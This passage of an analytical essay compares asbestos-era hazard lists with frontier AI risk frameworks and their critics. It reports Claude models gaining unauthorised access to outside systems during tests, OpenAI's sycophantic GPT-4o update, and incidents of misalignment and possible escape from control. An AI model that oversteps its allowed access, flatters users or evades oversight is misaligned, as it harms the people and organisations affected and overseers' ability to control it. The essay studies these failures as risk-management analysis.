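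The figures are better evidence that attention persists than that it becomes more concentrated. Annual articles on the top twenty chemicals rose by 70 per cent over the decade, but the total number of links doubled, so the top twenty's share fell by about 15 per cent. If attention simply went to the chemicals that already had the most, that share should have grown.

A publication count also doesn't measure how harmful researchers believe a chemical is. A toxicologist may write a tenth paper on cadmium because the equipment is at hand, while believing that some untested solvent is probably worse. The count doesn't show why a study was worth doing either. People still breathe and swallow lead, and a new paper may find harm at a dose previously thought safe. Grandjean and colleagues did not try to judge whether individual studies were justified, and they counted an article that measured a chemical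 once the same as a full review of its effects.

The more serious difficulty in applying this research to asbestos is that the researchers compared one substance with another. They found that well-known chemicals draw attention away from neglected ones, or at least that neglected ones get little, whereas mesothelioma was a neglected harm of a well-known substance. Heavy research on a substance might speed up the discovery of its other harms. Wagner, for example, found the tumour in a post he had because of research on dust diseases.

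### From minutes to decades

The participants in these experiments worked alone for less than an hour, with little at stake. The asbestos inspectors worked over thirty years, with colleagues and libraries to consult and employers to placate. An institution can correct its members' errors, for example by having a second doctor read each scan, but it can also preserve an error long after the person who made it has retired.

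Attention to one danger is most likely to weaken the search for others through lists, because even a brief psychological error made while drawing up a list can affect everyone who uses it later. A fault tree has a fixed set of entries, as do the printed forms that government departments rely on. Merewether put lung and pleural cancers in one category, so nobody who later used his total could tell from it that some of the tumours might be different. The British regulations similarly fixed a list of dangerous processes, and for decades researchers used factories on that list to judge the safety of asbestos.

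Individual psychology explains much less about why nobody changed the form. Officials could have added a line at any time, and their failure to do so probably had more to do with cost, habit and the wish to avoid a quarrel with employers. The laboratory figures can't be applied to regulators either. The students moved between 16 and 28 per cent of the missing probability to "other", but that gives no reason to think a regulator underrates unknown diseases by the same fraction.

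A study of the link would need groups of professionals, more time and a harm that the participants had not already thought of. Suppose researchers recruited teams of occupational physicians and inspectors and asked each team to manage a fictional industrial dust for six months. Every fortnight the team would receive a new batch of medical records. Scattered through them would be the same few cases of an unusual tumour, in people whose exposure had been brief and long ago. The researchers would assign the teams at random to one of three versions:

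1. The records contain no other disease caused by the dust.
2. The dust also scars the lungs, and nothing the team does reduces the scarring.
3. The dust also scars the lungs, and the scarring declines after the team introduces controls.

The researchers would record whether each team noticed the tumours, how likely it thought another serious disease was, and how much of its budget it spent on tracing former workers. If a known disease distracts people, teams in the two versions with scarring should notice the tumours less often than teams in the first version. If success makes people overconfident, teams whose controls worked should spend less on tracing former workers than teams whose controls failed, even if both were equally good at noticing tumours. Since one known harm makes another more likely, teams that knew of the scarring should give another disease a higher probability than teams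 in the first version do. Even if their estimates were only as high, that would suggest they were underrating the risk.

Such a study would be expensive. If 60 per cent of teams noticed the tumours in one version and 30 per cent in another, the researchers would need about 42 teams for each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The teams might also guess that an experiment about a fictional dust contained a surprise, and look harder than they would at work.

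Researchers could use regulatory records to study this question over decades, which an experiment cannot do. Among chemicals with one established harm, they could compare those that a government controlled promptly with those where a lawsuit or an election delayed the rules. For each chemical, they would count the studies that tested for a different harm before and after the controls. A relative fall in those studies after prompt control would suggest that managing the first harm had weakened the search for others. Researchers would need to account for production, because controls often reduce the use of a chemical, and scientists have good reason to lose interest in a chemical when few people are still exposed to it.

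## Listed and unlisted hazards in AI risk management

Companies that build the most capable AI models also use lists to manage risk. Most publish a *frontier safety framework*, a policy that names a few severe risks, sets a threshold for each and describes the safeguards that apply once a model crosses it. After checking a model against every risk on its list, a company may conclude that the model is safe to release. That conclusion is correct only if the unlisted risks are small, and tests for the listed risks give little evidence about whether they are.

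### From a list of risks to a release

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. One concerns *misaligned* models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

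| Risk | Threshold | Main safeguards Anthropic plans |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, security against theft of the model |
| New chemical or biological weapons | A model could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need | The same protections for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
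| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Models have enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Published accounts of the models' abilities and tendencies, and of how Anthropic monitors them |
| Automated research | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or automation plausibly doubles the speed of AI progress | Much stronger security, and logs of all critical AI development work |

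"Doubling" here means two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms normally increase a model's effective scale ninefold in a year, doubling would mean an 81-fold increase in a year. Anthropic revised this threshold in both April and July 2026 and acknowledges that it has been hard to define.

Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists write a Risk Report. For each listed risk, they describe the tests and safeguards, estimate the remaining danger, and explain whether the benefits justify it. They also write a separate analysis of any much more capable model when it comes out. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to release. The board and an outside trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. GovAI notes that the process still relies largely on the company's own reporting.

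The policy used to be stricter in one respect. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A risk qualified for tracking only if it was plausible, measurable, severe and either sudden or irreversible, and if it added to what people could already do without AI models. Google DeepMind has based its thresholds on the main foreseeable paths to severe harm.

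All these thresholds are based on what a model can do, which is only a proxy for the harm it will cause. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts them with American aviation rules, under which a failure that prevents a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies can rarely give such a figure. A threshold for one harm also gives little information about others, as was true of the British dust limit calculated from asbestosis.

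Many developers judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this can let the total risk climb unnoticed. If each release were allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the one before, the tenth could be 2.6 times as risky as the original baseline. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the board and the trust to approve the report when such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

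### Provisions for unforeseen risks

In March 2025, Anthropic's policy required "a compelling case" that the company was not overlooking any substantial risk. Version 3.4 instead requires Anthropic to publish its criteria for choosing risks and discuss any other factors that matter. Anthropic says the policy's narrow focus is deliberate, and it covers less extreme harms in its usage policy and its research on social effects. The new version is arguably more honest, because nobody could have made a compelling case about risks that had not been thought of yet.

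A similar claim still appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which devotes about two of its 186 pages to defending the statement that "threat modeling is sufficient". The statement is in the part on misalignment, so it covers only how misaligned models might cause a catastrophe. The report also lists limitations, including that some forms of misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than Anthropic expects.

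The planned logs may be more useful against an unforeseen risk than any such argument, because staff can later search them for a problem that nobody had in mind when the company made them. A register of everyone who had worked with asbestos would have had the same advantage.

Developers can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a structured process to identify other risks. Ziosi and colleagues note that the code directs attention to a model's tendencies, its access to tools and the setting in which people use it, as well as its abilities. Evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected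 behaviour, which is important because testers can notice strange behaviour that they hadn't named in advance.

### What the critics want

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make the most direct criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to end in disaster, though they speak only for themselves. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, and say a good framework should help a company avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and avoid the ones it cannot yet detect. They reviewed five frameworks, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, and found that these largely lacked the third kind of help.

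Collman and colleagues argue that a company which releases a model after checking only the listed risks is treating all other risks as negligible, whatever its staff privately believe. OpenAI's 2023 framework promised a continual search for unknown categories of catastrophic risk "as they emerge", but Collman and colleagues object that a company also needs protection before they emerge.

Collman and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic's 2025 policy, in which Anthropic wrote that very persuasive models might be dangerous, but that it did not understand the risk well enough to make commitments about it. They rightly say that poor understanding is no evidence of low risk. But the example suits an argument about unconceived harms less well than it first appears to, because Anthropic had thought of this harm and left it out, as British officials did with mesothelioma in 1969. Companies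 do sometimes extend their lists, as Google DeepMind did in September 2025 when it added harmful manipulation to its framework.

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish a probability for the total risk, including the part that nobody has foreseen. They point out that NASA publishes estimates of catastrophic failure. Publishing a number would at least expose the assumption that the unlisted part is close to zero. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people underestimate this part when they work from a short list. NASA can partly check its estimates against how components perform, but an AI company would have little to check its figure against. A precise number with no method behind it might create more false confidence than admitting ignorance would.

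Ziosi and colleagues explain why methods from other industries do not transfer easily to AI. In a *hazard and operability study*, engineers go through a design piece by piece and ask what would happen if a quantity such as flow were zero, or higher or lower than intended. In a chemical plant, considering "no flow" in a cooling pipe can lead them to identify a risk of explosion that no one had thought of. The procedure reduces the need for imagination, but it depends on knowing what each part should do. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and its parts do not have separate, well-understood functions.

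Catalogues of AI risks help, though Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning that they can give "a misleading sense of completeness". Databases of past incidents have a different bias, because people tend to report events that attract publicity. Ziosi and colleagues list identifying unknown risks as an open problem and do not offer a solution.

In 2025, Siméon Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, recommended open-ended red teaming as a partial remedy for unlisted hazards. In ordinary *red teaming*, testers try to make a model do a particular harmful thing, such as explain how to build a weapon. In open-ended red teaming, they look for any harm, and the company can add new risks they discover to its list.

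*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with stories: one group would regularly write detailed scenarios of AI disasters, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate their probability and cost. Keeping the groups apart presumably stops writers from overrating a disaster because they described it vividly. The proposal is modelled on an exercise in which the American government had insurers estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The AI scenarios would be as detailed as the instructions for that exercise, which gave the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

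They want to counter what they call the Lucretius problem, inferring future dangers only from past ones. In their simplest model, disasters arrive at random and the expected yearly loss is their average frequency multiplied by their average cost. In an invented example, a type of AI system has caused ten accidents in five years at £2 million each. An analyst who uses only this record expects to lose £4 million a year. If the writers then describe a £20 billion disaster and the underwriters give it a one-in-a-thousand chance each year, it adds £20 million, making the estimate six times as large without any new accident.

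A disaster that nobody describes still adds nothing to the total, and the total doesn't show how much is missing. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot remove this kind of ignorance. A team of writers in 1931 could have imagined that asbestos caused cancer, since doctors already knew about the cancers of the Erz Mountains miners. They would have had less reason to think of cancer in the lining of the chest, and the underwriters would have had almost nothing to base a probability on.

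### The case for a short list

Companies have a reasonable defence for focusing on listed hazards. Nobody can search for every possible harm, and when staff and time are limited, a weapon that could kill millions deserves more of both than a vague worry. Testers can also measure whether a model gives useful help with a known weapon, and a company can act on the result.

An unlimited search for harms quickly becomes impractical. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 100,000 conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 typical conversations have slightly less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 cases daily. Skilled testers will do better because they choose their conversations well, but some harms will appear only after release, and the company then has to notice them.

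This defence justifies spending most of the effort on a few severe risks, but not inferring that the others are small. Choosing risks partly because they are measurable can also leave out a danger that is already known, as happened with the 1969 dust limit. A company can reduce this problem by publishing what it left out and why, and by keeping some testers free to look for risks of any kind.

### Three failures

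Recent failures help to show whether AI companies are missing harms they never conceived of or harms they had not measured.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and made it so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's report the following month, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explained that the update had done well in standard tests and user trials, though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or their real interests. OpenAI promised to add such tests and to treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a release.

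Sycophancy was a harm that had been conceived but not measured. Researchers had published work on it for years, and OpenAI's staff had discussed it. Good results on measured qualities did outweigh a doubt about an unmeasured one in this case. But those results concerned usefulness and popularity, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that success against weapons risks had made anyone less watchful.

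A second failure concerned hacking, one of the best-known dangers of AI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

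Anthropic reported three of these incidents in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. In August, while preparing records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, staff found transcripts that the search had missed and discovered a fourth incident, from January. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, but found no other cases as serious.

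Anthropic knew that a model could break into real systems, but it was wrong about which tests had exposed real systems to that danger, and its first count of them was too low. It could correct the count because it had kept the transcripts, whereas the specimens from Duguid's Manchester autopsies were gone by the time anyone wanted to re-examine them.

The last failure involved a risk on Anthropic's own list. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, including content related to known chemical and biological weapons. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and the blogger says this retroactively worsened its risk rating. A complete list of hazards would not have prevented this failure,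 which resembles weak enforcement of the asbestos regulations more than masking.

Teams of AI agents could produce a harm that is harder to list because it would depend on how people combine the models. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because someone else might act. Agents that share a task might likewise each leave the checking to another, and a company that tested each agent alone would miss the problem, however good its tests were. Asbestos inspectors made a similar mistake when they judged the material by its effects in factories and overlooked the people who cut and removed it elsewhere. But anyone who knows about diffusion of responsibility can think of the harm from agent teams, so it counts as conceived even where nobody measures it.

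None of the three failures involved an unconceived harm either, but we wouldn't expect a sample of known failures to include one, because a harm nobody has thought of would be missing from every published account. The three failures show that companies overlook harms that have already been conceived, but we can't use them to estimate how many unconceived harms remain.

### Low risk and weak tests

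A verdict of "low risk" can rest on either good or poor tests that found nothing. METR made this distinction in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because the safeguards or the training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

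An invented example shows why the second judgement matters. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of being dangerous, and safe models always pass the tests. If the tests miss 5 per cent of dangerous models, the chance that a model is dangerous falls to one in 181 once it passes. If they miss 60 per cent, the chance falls only to one in 16, even though the published result is the same.

A model's limited ability is a sound reason to think it safe, but that reason no longer holds as models improve. With asbestos, current exposures looked safe because the diseases they caused had not had time to appear. Similarly, a misaligned model might look safe because it cannot yet do much harm. In both cases, a good safety record so far is weak evidence of future safety.

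The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after its feedback.

METR has drawn the same distinction for automated research. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from it very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the July models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

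In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out its earlier threshold for automated research was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". By August, according to the security blogger, it had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its best tests of research ability had also stopped being informative because the models scored near the top.

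Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause on 30 November in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A developer that believed its list of hazards guaranteed safety would have had little reason to pause. But companies seem to have become more cautious mainly after something went wrong. In September, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some training after a wave of misalignment incidents. She added that there were still no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to escape human control.

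### AI as the new asbestos

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, has compared AI to asbestos. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on AI policy, summarises his argument that both are extremely useful, invisibly embedded everywhere and very hard to clean up if a problem appears. His comparison is about how widely people use something before they understand it, and does not imply that attention to one harm hid another.

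*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* makes a related comparison with PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Around 1961, toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont found signs that low doses enlarged rats' livers, and the company suppressed the evidence. The essay suggests that some harms from AI may also build up slowly. A program that always ranks certain job applicants slightly lower is harder to catch than one that openly rejects them, but could do as much damage over time.

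The essay comes closer to describing masking in its account of American regulators before the late 1960s, who concentrated on acute poisoning and paid less attention to the effects of low doses. According to the essay, this focus was not necessarily wrong, because the evidence of acute harm was obvious. The essay also lists weaknesses in comparing AI to chemicals: new AI models keep appearing, small changes can alter how safe they are, and restrictions on them can limit free expression in a way that restrictions on chemicals do not.

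Zittrain's point about cleaning up applies more to some AI systems than to others. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, while asbestos insulation stays in a building for decades. But a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded copies, and it may be costly to remove a model from a hospital or bank that has reorganised its work around it.

### Which forms of masking have a counterpart

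The claim that rules fit only the known harm also applies to AI. Companies attach their strictest safeguards to listed risks, so a filter trained to recognise questions about weapons offers little protection against flattery or a careless team of AI agents. Unlike in 1931, the companies usually know they are leaving something out, and some explain why.

There is little sign that assessors misread new harms as familiar ones. Pathologists counted some mesotheliomas as lung cancers, but nobody mistook the problem for a different listed risk in any of the three failures. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong but could not say exactly what, which is closer to having no category for the problem than to using the wrong one.

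Work on listed risks probably takes some time and money from the search for unlisted ones, since the same specialists could do either. To find out how much, researchers would need to know how companies divide their staff and computing power, and what they would have done without the lists. Work on listed risks can also help uncover unlisted ones. Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident because it was gathering records for an outside evaluator, much as research on dust diseases put Wagner in a position to recognise mesothelioma.

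False confidence, the part of the masking claim that worries critics most, has the weakest support. Collman and colleagues infer it from what the frameworks omit, but a company may omit a risk because of cost, competition or the lack of a good test. Anthropic became less sure of its assessments during 2026, while still working from its list. Its confidence could grow if the tests improve and the incidents stop, as confidence in asbestos grew after the dust controls had begun to work.
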